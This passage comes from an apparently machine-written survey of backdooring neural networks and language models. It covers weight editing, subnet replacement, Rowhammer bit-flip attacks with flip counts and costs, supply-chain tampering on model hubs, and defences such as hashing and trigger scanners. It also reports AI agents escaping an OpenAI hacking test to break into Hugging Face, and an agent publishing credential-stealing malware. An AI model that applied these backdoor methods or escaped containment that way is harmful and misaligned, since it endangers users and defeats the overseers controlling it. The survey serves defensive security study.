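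The pattern matches Wang and colleagues' results, where every editor could handle a tiny classifier but most failed on a language model. But repairing a model is probably harder than backdooring it. Takehi and colleagues found that Astra could remove an obstacle to an ability that Qwen already had, but made little difference to the mathematics of another small model, which rarely got stuck in loops. A simple backdoor requires no new ability. A news classifier can already answer "Sports", and the edit only has to make it give that answer when the trigger appears.

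Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, is more sceptical about what the agents understand. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools, and asked what each network did. Opus recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of photographs, and could name what each output stood for. Ahmed then reordered the outputs of one network without changing what it computed. Opus correctly grouped the four vehicle outputs, but called them animals because it named them according to the usual order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

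Opus seemed to calculate real patterns from the numbers, then fill in their meaning from datasets it remembered. Given a classifier that was 99.6% accurate on satellite images, it was 70% confident that the network recognised animals. Wang and colleagues' image classifiers used CIFAR-10 and a set of digits, both well known, so their editors may also have benefited from familiarity with the data. WeightBench partly guards against this by scrambling the order of its networks' weights, so that an agent can't rely on remembering where something is.

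Ahmed ran most of his tests only once and did not test editing. Following 125,000 weights through a network may be impossible without tools, but the agents in the other studies could write programs to do it. Misreading the weights is also less of a problem for an attacker, who knows what the target model is for and can find a bad edit by running the edited model. An auditor who has only the weights and doesn't know what behaviour to look for can't check a reading this way.

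## Altering a model that is already deployed

The edits described so far happen before release, so the attacker still has to get somebody to run the altered model. An attacker who changes a model that the victim has already tested and deployed avoids this problem, but needs access to the victim's machine to change either the model file or the copy of the weights in memory. The attacker can do most of the calculation beforehand on their own computer.

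### Overwriting a strip of the stored network

In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who can write to a model file but can't analyse the model. They argue that a malicious script on somebody's laptop could overwrite part of a file, but is much less likely to run the model and compute gradients there. Their method, subnet replacement, doesn't require the script to do either.

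The attacker first trains a very narrow image network, often with just one filter per layer, to recognise the trigger. Training minimises the average of

S(x)² + λ(S(x′) − a)²

where S is the narrow network's single output, x is an ordinary image, x′ is the same image with the trigger, a is a large number such as 20, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. The trained network outputs about 0 for ordinary images and about 20 for triggered ones. The attacker writes its weights over a strip of the same shape in the victim's network, sets the connections between the strip and the rest to zero, and links the strip's output to the target class.

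Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 12 for "cat" and 1 for "bird". The strip adds 20 to the "bird" score only when the trigger is present, which raises it to 21 and makes the model classify the photograph as a bird.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's weight values because the strip's output now depends only on the image and the strip's own weights. The same strip therefore works in any network with that architecture. Qi and colleagues confirmed this by attacking ten separately trained copies of each of four architectures. The attacker does need to know the architecture in order to give the strip the right shape and position. The attacker also needs some unlabelled images similar to the victim's, and write access to the file or to the weights as a program loads them.

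What the attacker can't know is how useful the overwritten strip was. The table shows median results on the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Network | Images | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.2 points |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 0.6 points |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 3.5 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 9.4 points |
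| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.9% | 1.3 points |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 100% | 5.7 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 99.9% | 13.6 points |

Wide networks such as VGG-16 have many spare filters, and the strip takes up less than 0.05% of VGG-16. MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones, has few spare filters, and a user might well notice a 9 to 14 point drop in accuracy.

These figures come from simulations in which the researchers changed the weights directly. They also demonstrated the attack on Windows and Linux machines in their laboratory by swapping in the strip while a program was loading the model. This left the file on disk unchanged, so comparing it with the original would not reveal the change.

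### How a memory fault changes a weight

An attacker who can't write to the file or interfere with its loading may still be able to change the weights in memory. Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) holds each bit as an electrical charge in a cell and refreshes the charge many times a second. A program that accesses one row of cells rapidly and repeatedly can make neighbouring rows lose charge faster than the refresh restores it, which flips some of their bits. This technique, called Rowhammer, needs no special equipment, and the program doesn't need permission to write to the memory it disturbs.

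For a backdoor, the attacker usually has to know the model's weights exactly, because the attack depends on choosing particular bits. The attacker must also run a program on the same physical machine as the model, and that machine's memory must have weak cells that flip. The attacker has to survey each memory module separately to find these cells, since they differ even between modules of the same make. The right part of the model must then be stored in the right weak cells. *Tossing in the Dark*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, describes an attack that needs only partial knowledge of the model, but the other requirements remain.

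The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. Many deployed models store each weight as an 8-bit whole number, where the largest possible change from one flip is 128 steps out of a range of 256. Full-precision models use 32 bits per weight in a format like scientific notation:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

A weight of 0.75 has an exponent of 126. Flipping the exponent's last bit makes it 127 and doubles the weight to 1.5. Flipping the exponent's first bit instead makes the weight about 2.5 × 10³⁸, which would wreck the model.

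### From 84 flips to one

*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) presented the first method for planting a backdoor by flipping bits in a deployed model. The attacker finds the neurons with the most influence on the target class, designs a trigger that activates them strongly, and then adjusts a few weights in the last layer. In an often-quoted result, flipping 84 of the 88 million weight bits in a ResNet-18 gave a 92% success rate but cut clean accuracy by almost ten points. A version that did less damage to accuracy needed 413 flips.

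In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) treated each bit as an unknown that can be 0 or 1, and searched for the best trigger and bit flips together, with a limit on the number of flips. The attack needed 3.4 flips on average for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and about 165 for the much wider VGG-16.

A low count of bit flips can be misleading, because a well-designed trigger can fool an unaltered model. When Bai and colleagues varied the trigger size on CIFAR-10 images, attacks with a patch of 6 by 6 pixels needed 14.9 flips on average, while attacks with a patch of 16 by 16, which covers a quarter of the image, needed 0.1. Most of the attacks with the larger patch changed no weights, so the model had no backdoor in the usual sense.

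Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of bit flips to one for full-precision models with an attack called OneFlip. They choose the bit first and design the trigger around it. Nearly all weights in the last layer lie between −1 and 1, so a flip that raises one of them to 1.5, say, makes it unusually large. The trigger then makes the neuron feeding that weight produce a high output. An output of 10, for example, adds 15 to the target class's score and less to the others'. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 14% of the time without the flip and 99.96% with it. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) introduced a one-flip attack for models with lower-precision weights.

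| Attack | Model and images | Clean images used | Flips | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 128 | 84 | 91.9% | 91.9%, 82.3% |
| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 128 | 413 | 93.2% | 91.9%, 89.1% |
| Bai and colleagues | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 512 | 3.4 | 95.6% | 69.50%, 69.45% |
| | VGG-16, ImageNet | 512 | 164.6 | 99.9% | 73.3%, 72.9% |
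| Li and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1 | 99.96% | 87.45%, 87.44% |
| | Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1,024 | 1 | 99.3% | 81.07%, 81.07% |

Needing one flip instead of ten makes a bigger difference than it may seem. Computers hand out memory in pages of 32,768 bits. An attacker can influence which physical page holds a piece of the model, but each bit keeps its position within the page, so the page must have a weak cell at exactly that position. Li and colleagues found 11,660 cells on two test machines that would flip from 0 to 1, the direction their attack needs. If all of these had been in one machine and evenly spread, the chance of a match for one particular bit would be

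1 − e^(−11,660/32,768) ≈ 30%

An attack that needed ten particular bits on ten different pages would have about a six in a million chance of finding a match for all of them. OneFlip needs only one bit, and its CIFAR-10 network had at least 69 candidate weights for every target class, so a match is almost certain.

Finding which weights to change can take days of computation. On an Nvidia H100, OneFlip's search took 24 minutes for the CIFAR-10 network and 72 hours for the vision transformer, which would cost less than $1 and about $144 respectively at $2 per GPU-hour. A version of Rakin and colleagues' method adapted to full-precision models took between four hours and five days. OneFlip searches for every usable weight, so an attacker who needed only a few could stop much sooner.

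### Flipping bits while the victim fine-tunes

If a company fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private, an attacker doesn't know the exact weights. *WBP* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by flipping bits during fine-tuning. The attacker can use the public model to choose flips in advance that make its internal representation of triggered inputs very different from that of clean ones. The same flips work whatever task the victim is training for. As few as 11 flips were enough, and the average success rate was 99.3%.

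This attack falls between poisoning and tampering with a deployed model. The victim runs the training, as in third-party poisoning, but the attacker corrupts the weights instead of the data. Flips made in a deployed model disappear when the victim reloads it from disk, whereas Li and colleagues note that flips made near the end of training can become a permanent part of the saved model. However, the attacker has to be on the right machine during training, which for many models lasts only a few hours.

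### Results on real memory

Rakin et al. and Bai et al. calculated which bits to flip and evaluated the altered models in software, without using Rowhammer to produce the flips. Tol, Islam et al. (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, were the first to carry out the whole attack on real hardware, and they described the earlier simulations as often unrealistic. Li et al. later flipped individual bits on two desktop computers with DDR3 and DDR4 memory, two common generations of DRAM.

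The main problem on real hardware is that Rowhammer flips bits the attacker didn't choose. Roy, Wang and colleagues (*ROBBIN*, 2026) measured these unwanted flips on three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers. Between 7% and 61% of the pages had at least one weak cell. Tol and colleagues designed their method to flip one bit per page, but on one module, an attack on VGG-16 that used 112 pages caused 3,409 flips and had a success rate of about 63%.

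OneFlip also did badly. On VGG-16, clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to between 53% and 75%, depending on the memory module, and the attack's success rate was 70% to 86%. The comparison may be harsh, because Roy and colleagues hammered the memory long enough to make every weak cell flip reliably, and used the same trigger size and position for every method. Li and colleagues had found far fewer weak cells on their machines. Even so, a backdoor that needs only one flip in theory can be ruined by the other flips that hammering causes.

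Roy and colleagues' own attack accounts for every flip. They survey the module, try up to 20 weak pages for each important part of the model, and keep the page whose full set of flips most helps the backdoor without reducing accuracy too much. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on all three modules, with clean accuracy above 83%. It took 70 to 434 flips in models with 8-bit weights, so the number needed in practice returned to its 2019 level.

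Here too, the trigger alone accounted for much of the attack's success. On a small ResNet with unaltered weights, it worked 62% of the time with 8-bit weights and 49% with full precision. The flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%.

### Shared memory and the newest attack

Most large models run on separate graphics cards with their own memory. Once the weights are loaded there, flipping bits in the computer's main memory no longer affects them. Many laptops and small devices instead have a graphics processor that shares the main memory. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, November 2026) describes an attack on such a machine, in which a program running on the CPU altered the weights that the graphics processor then used.

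Across three image classifiers, each at two levels of precision, the attack needed between 70 and 1,701 flips, and its success rate averaged 88.9%. Clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point in the best case and by 11 points in a full-precision ResNet-50. All the planned flips occurred where the researchers had predicted.

The attacker in this study needs considerable control over the machine. The malicious program has to pause the victim's program twice, first to move the chosen weights onto weak pages and then to flip the bits. On Linux, a program can normally pause another only if both belong to the same user or the first has administrator rights. Someone with that much access might be able to change the model more simply, though flipping bits leaves the model file untouched.

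Wang, Roy and Fei also tested a defence that computes a digital fingerprint of the weights just before the model's first use and compares it with the correct one, which can detect any altered bit. The check took about a fifth of a second for the 24-megabyte ResNet-50 with 8-bit weights. At the same speed, checking a 16-gigabyte language model would take about two minutes. A single check at loading would miss bits flipped afterwards, so a long-running service would have to repeat it.

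### Servers and large language models

Servers commonly use error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair mistakes. The usual kind corrects any single wrong bit in a short block, so it would undo the one flip that OneFlip depends on. But Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ECC.fail*, still carried out Rowhammer attacks on DDR4 servers with this kind of memory. Their work doesn't cover neural networks, and a backdoor would also need the flips to fall on useful weights.

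Newer hardware is generally harder to attack, as *ρHammer* (2025) acknowledges, but the paper presents a method that makes Rowhammer work again on recent Intel processors. Another team has flipped bits in the memory of separate graphics cards, but according to Wang, Roy and Fei, graphics processors' software interfaces hide the physical addresses, which makes it hard to place chosen weights on weak cells.

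Model size is a further obstacle. The largest model in the BridgeHammer experiments takes up about 97 megabytes, while a language model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, about 165 times as much. Roy and colleagues leave transformer-based language models to future work.

Forcing a language model to write a whole command would probably also take far more flips than changing a classifier's answer. Lazarus rewrites about 84,000 weights for a command of seven tokens. If each weight has 16 bits and half of those bits change, that is about 670,000 flips, nearly 400 times the most BridgeHammer needed. A flip could do more damage outside the weights. Researchers have used Rowhammer to corrupt the dictionary a language model uses to convert text into tokens. This changed the safety instructions the model received without altering any weights.

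## Who could implant a backdoor, and at which stage

A Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the victim's machine, but many people can influence a model before it reaches that machine. An open model is trained on text by millions of web authors and on examples that suppliers sell to its developer. After its release, volunteers compress or modify it, a hosting company stores the results, and users download a copy and later replace it with a newer one. Some of these people can change only the training data. Editing the weights takes few resources, but it is an option only for those who can already write to a model file or publish a copy of one.

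| Stage | Who has influence | What they can change | What cheap editing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and pretraining | Anyone who publishes on the web | Text that a crawler may collect | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning | Data suppliers, contractors, owners of sites that agents visit | Training examples | Nothing |
| Training systems | Employees, intruders | Data, code and saved checkpoints | A way to alter a finished checkpoint without another training run |
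| Publication | The developer, or a thief with the developer's account | The official release | A change that takes minutes and does little harm to the model's other abilities |
| Conversion, merging and adapters | Anyone with a hub account | Their own copy | Less need for training hardware and examples |
| Hosting | The hosting company, its staff, intruders | Stored files | A small change prepared in advance |
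| Updates and deployment | Anyone who can replace the file or run programs on the same machine | The weights the victim runs next | The same as for hosting |

The table leaves out people who can only send questions to a closed model, because questions don't change its weights. If the company later trains on users' conversations, these people supply a small part of the training data, but they still can't edit the weights directly.

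### Web authors, suppliers and insiders

People who publish web pages can influence fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Many developers teach an agent to browse or use tools by recording a stronger "teacher" model as it carries out tasks, then fine-tuning a cheaper model on the recordings. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks in which someone controls some of the pages or tool outputs that the teacher sees. Instructions hidden in them made the teacher take a harmful action while a trigger was in view, and each recording of this became a poisoned example. One test produced 200 poisoned examples out of 4,000, and another 1,242 out of 54,000.

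This attacker needs no access to the dataset or the weights, but must know which actions the agent software accepts and roughly how the teacher model will respond. Boisvert and colleagues also tested attacks by a supplier who sells poisoned recordings and by a provider who releases a backdoored base model for others to fine-tune. All three attacks worked, and a small number of poisoned recordings was enough to make an agent leak confidential information more than 80% of the time. Only the base model provider could have edited the weights instead.

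Employees often have access to both the data and the weights. Reese and colleagues cite a news report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged model training by altering code. Most of the other insider cases they describe involve theft, but they point out that the same access would let someone hide a trigger.

Editing gives an insider more choice about when to act. The insider in Bowers and colleagues' study had to add poisoned examples before training began. Someone who can overwrite a finished checkpoint can wait until safety testing is over, and a review of the training data would find nothing wrong. The developer can detect such an edit by recording a hash of the checkpoint (a short digital fingerprint computed from the whole file) before testing starts and comparing it with the hash of the file being released. This works only if the insider can't change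 the recorded hash too.

### Copies, merges and updates

An uploader can edit a model's weights without breaking into anything. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The labels mean somebody has removed the model's safety training. Makers of "abliterated" models, one common kind, usually do this by editing the weights directly. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing a request, then calculate new weights that can no longer produce activity in that direction.

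Users of these models have therefore already accepted edited weights from a stranger. An uploader already changing the weights could add a backdoor for little extra money. Comparing the file with the original would reveal changes with or without a backdoor, so it wouldn't show whether any were malicious.

Volunteers also convert models to GGUF, a file format for running them on personal computers, and usually lower their precision in the process. Lowering the precision changes most of the weights, so a simple comparison with the original is again useless.

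Merging two models by averaging their weights should weaken many edits. Suppose someone merges a Lazarus-edited model with the original in equal parts, and the edited neuron's original weights are small enough to ignore. The weighted sum z for the trigger falls from 6 to 3, which cuts the neuron's output from 35.9 to 8.6. The merge also halves the neuron's column, so the push towards the attacker's token drops to about an eighth of its previous strength. This protects users who merge models themselves, but not those who download a finished merge, because the uploader could have inserted the edit after merging.

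Hosting companies store copies of models that thousands of people trust. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz found flaws in Hugging Face that gave them unauthorised access to public and private models. An attacker could use such flaws to change the models.

In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a data-processing machine. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the company's later timeline, adds that the agents obtained write permissions,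 but the company found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped.

Weight editing's lower resource needs would have made little difference in the Hugging Face intrusion. Anyone can download a public model, so an attacker can prepare an altered copy in advance, by editing weights or poisoning training data, and needs access only to replace the original. The agents were inside the company's systems for about two and a half days, which would have been long enough even to fine-tune a small model.

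An uploader can use an update to attack people who have already examined a model. The main case in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) involved an uploader called Mir2k, who published two uncensored models with a Windows trojan hidden at the end of each file. At first nothing activated it. On 26 November the uploader rewrote the models' chat templates, the small programs that format a conversation before the model reads it, so that the models would display a request to run a command that unpacked the trojan. Anyone who had read the original templates would have found no such instruction, and software that automatically fetches the latest version would have downloaded the new ones. Users can avoid this by keeping to the exact version they have examined and treating each update as a new model.

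### Write access at a frontier developer and a small company

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for stored weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest attacker a company's defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
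| SL2 | A skilled professional | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, up to $1 million and several months |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, up to $10 million and a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years |

Attackers at every level can easily afford the edit. Dabholkar and colleagues' most expensive content-moderation run cost about $33, including the graphics card, or about 3% of the amateur's $1,000 budget. Fine-tuning a small model costs even less. The amateur still can't backdoor a well-defended model, because breaking in costs far more than that budget.

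RAND designed these levels to prevent theft, and a defense against theft may not prevent tampering. A thief has to copy out the whole file, which is about 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-weight model, so a company can make theft harder by limiting how much data leaves its systems. That limit wouldn't stop an attacker from sending in a seven-neuron Lazarus edit, whose 84,000 weights take up about 168 kilobytes.

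But someone who wants to edit a closed model must first read its weights. In Wang and colleagues' work, editing required the weights even when the editor couldn't run the model, and Zeng and colleagues ran thousands of recorded sessions through their target models. An intruder at a frontier developer would have to steal the file or do this work on the company's own machines, where it might attract attention. The edit would also have to survive any later training and compression before the company released the model. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them, which makes the weights harder to read or overwrite.

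A small company that runs an open model has neither protection. The attacker can download the same model and prepare the edit at home. If the company keeps its copy in ordinary cloud storage, a stolen password for an account with write access may be enough to swap the file. Editing doesn't make that password easier to steal, but it makes the attacker less likely to damage the model in a way the company would notice.

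RAND also measured attackers by the number of people and months they could commit, but AI agents make that scale harder to apply. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents in that incident carried out about 17,600 recorded actions in four and a half days. They were unusually capable and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this will happen. It does suggest that an operation RAND would have assigned to a team over several months may take much less time.

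States have the most ways to implant a backdoor. Besides breaking into a developer's systems, a government may be able to pressure a company within its jurisdiction. A developer can also plant a backdoor in its own official release, leaving customers with no clean original to compare it with.

### Getting people to run the copy

The best-known demonstration of distributing an edited model is PoisonGPT, from July 2023. Researchers at Mithril Security, a French company, used ROME to change one fact in GPT-J, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name resembling that of GPT-J's developer. Its accuracy on a standard test was within about 0.1 percentage points of the original's. GPT-J was also one of the models on which Li and colleagues later tested BadEdit.

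PoisonGPT had no trigger and gave its false answer to anyone who asked, so it wasn't a backdoor in the usual sense. It showed that an edited model could be uploaded to a major hub and still score normally on a benchmark, but not that many people would download it.

A more recent incident provides evidence about downloads, although the attackers used ordinary malware. In May 2026, a repository posing as an OpenAI release became one of the most popular on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) traced the attack to a script that came with the model and stole information from Windows computers. The page showed 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* described the figures as "almost certainly artificially inflated", so nobody knows how many people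 ran the script.

Popularity doesn't show that a repository contains a working model. One of the most popular fakes in a wave of impersonations had no neural network and served only the attacker, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026).

Uploading malicious models has also become easy to automate. On 24 November 2026, an AI agent published a fake version of a Llama model that had no weights but contained code for stealing credentials. When the agent tested the code on its own machine, it leaked its operator's keys (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). Five hours later, the same account published another model without weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day. JFrog, the security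 firm that discovered the campaign, found no real victims.

Two days later, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, or about one for every 650,000 repositories. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times in total. The number of people affected may be lower because one person can download a model several times.

These numbers don't show how common weight-level backdoors are. Düzgün's tool looks for malicious chat templates and for data hidden in parts of the file that programs normally ignore. It doesn't inspect the weight values, so every model in the BadEdit, Lazarus and *TrojanMaxxing* experiments could have passed the scan.

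None of these incidents is known to have involved a backdoor in the weights. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that attackers had used few of the threats they describe on a broad scale, although some of the tactics had appeared in the real world. Microsoft said in November that it had seen no real attack with Lazarus. This is only weak evidence that weight-level backdoors are rare, because a good edit in a large model could go unnoticed for a long time. Reese and colleagues also found that statistical analysis of the weights works best on small models and is much less effective on large ones, where the signs of a backdoor are too faint.

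A simpler possible explanation is that attackers have easier methods. Three of the five models in Düzgün's scan used only a malicious chat template. When a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added an instruction, hidden from the user, that told an agent to download and run a script. The effect on the victim is much the same as that of a backdoor, but the method requires no training data, calculation or graphics card. Attackers can also use malicious code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, which doesn't need a trigger.

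Weight editing appeals to attackers mainly because it's harder to find. A person can read a chat template in a few minutes, and a program can check whether a file contains anything after the last weight, but no one can read billions of weights. Making weight editing cheaper won't attract an attacker who can do the same damage for free by other means. Weight editing may become more attractive if hubs get better at blocking scripts and templates.

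### What each check can catch

No single check covers every route. The next table compares the main checks for backdoors that the victim trains into a model, backdoors already in a downloaded copy, and backdoors that an intruder adds to a file after its release.

| Check | Poisoned data in the victim's own training | Altered copy from an uploader | File changed after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Sometimes | No | No |
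| Hash or signature | No | Shows whether the file is the official one | Yes |
| Comparison with the original weights | No clean original exists | Useful if the two should be identical or nearly so | Yes |
| Malware scan | No | Finds scripts and hidden files, but not changed weights | The same |
| Microsoft's trigger scanner | Often, in tests on fine-tuned models | Often if fine-tuned, untested if edited | The same |
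| Limits on what an agent can do | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage |

Data filtering can catch some poisoned examples, but it can't detect a backdoor added by editing a model's weights. A company could inspect every document it trains on and still download a base model that already contains a backdoor.

Changing even one bit of a file gives it a completely different hash. If a publisher signs the hash of a model file with a private key, anyone can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered the file since. This check takes a few minutes at most for a 16-gigabyte model.

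A hash can also help track down copies of a malicious file. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories that Düzgün found. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) then found that one of the files was still available from Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. The hash published by Ollama matched the malicious file's, so the journalists could identify it without downloading the model. Disabling a repository doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded, but they can check their files against the hash.

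A valid signature doesn't mean that a model is safe. If poisoned training data gave the model a backdoor, the developer will sign the backdoored model. An uploader can also sign a malicious model, and someone who steals the developer's signing key can sign as the developer. The official hash can't be used to check a converted model, because conversion changes the file. Users can instead download the official release, check its hash and convert it themselves. Alternatively, an uploader can publish the exact conversion settings so that others can repeat the conversion and see whether the files match.

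Malware scanners have a similar limitation. Düzgün's tool can rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden program or the malicious template, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain in the rebuilt file.

### Microsoft's scanner and edited weights

In February 2026, Microsoft released *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues), which describes a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model's weights and needs no information about the trigger or its effect. The scanner relies on the finding that models memorize their poisoned training examples unusually well. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a chat model often outputs text from its fine-tuning data, including the trigger.

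The scanner first collects 510 outputs in this way, using different settings for how the model picks each word. It then looks for strings that keep recurring and tries them as triggers. Each candidate x gets a score, for which the researchers used these weightings when the backdoor produces a fixed output:

L(x) = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

The attention term is low when the model puts little attention on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, which is typical of triggers. The entropy term is low when the candidate makes the model's output very predictable, and the divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The scanner takes the ten lowest-scoring candidates and adds each to 24 unrelated questions. If any candidate makes the model answer all the questions in nearly the same way, the scanner reports a backdoor.

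In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed insult, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a sample that small is still consistent with a false positive rate as high as 25%.

The test conditions also favoured the scanner. For the fixed insult, the researchers replaced half of about 2,600 training examples with poisoned ones, all with the same trigger. Between 54% and 95% of the outputs they extracted contained that trigger, depending on the model. Bowers and colleagues needed only 32 poisoned examples among thousands, and a model might not repeat such a small set as readily. Pretraining poison is even harder to detect, because the documents aren't in chat format and the model goes through a lot of training afterwards.

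Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. An edited model may not leak its trigger, because neither BadEdit nor Lazarus trains the model to write it. The trigger would then appear among the 510 outputs only by chance, and if it didn't appear, the scanner would not test it.

If the trigger did get onto the list, part of the score could still help detect it. A Lazarus edit makes the model's output highly predictable and very different from normal, which should lower the entropy and divergence terms. The edit can't affect the attention term because it changes only the last feed-forward layer, which runs after the model has calculated all its attention. The scanner also tries each candidate on general questions, whereas a Lazarus trigger may work only when it appears in a tool's output during a coding task.

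The scanner would therefore probably miss most edited backdoors, though this would need testing. Similarly, Mahmoud and colleagues' detector did little better than guessing on a BadEdit backdoor after learning from a fine-tuned one. Microsoft itself recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers of a closed model can't use it. It is also less reliable when a trigger leads to varied outputs instead of a fixed one.

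The scanner needs only forward passes, which keeps the cost down. If each of the 510 outputs took 10 seconds, collecting them would take 85 minutes and cost about $3 at $2 per GPU-hour, plus the cost of scoring the candidates. That is reasonable for a company about to adopt a model. Scanning 3.27 million repositories at the same rate would cost nearly $10 million, although many of them don't contain a language model. The hub would also have to repeat the scan whenever an uploader changed the weights.

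### Limiting what a backdoor can do

A company that can't rule out a backdoor can still restrict the agent that runs the model. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that Papailiopoulos recommends verifying where a model came from, auditing its weights and limiting what agents can execute. These limits work the same way whether the backdoor came from a web page, a fine-tuning set or an edit to the weights.

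Such limits can't block every harmful action, because some look like the agent's normal work. The agents in Boisvert and colleagues' study leaked data through the same kind of tool calls that companies use for logging and customer records. The researchers note that in a deployment without outside network access, an attacker could aim for something else, such as deleting data or changing permissions. They also tried four guardrail models, which screen what an agent reads or does, and a detector that examines the weights, but none stopped the attacks.

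Removing a backdoor after finding it is also difficult. Reese and colleagues describe removing one completely without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may keep some of the hidden behaviour. If a clean original exists, replacing the whole file is safer than repairing it. A company whose own training data contained the poison has no such original, and may have to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the poisoned data was used.
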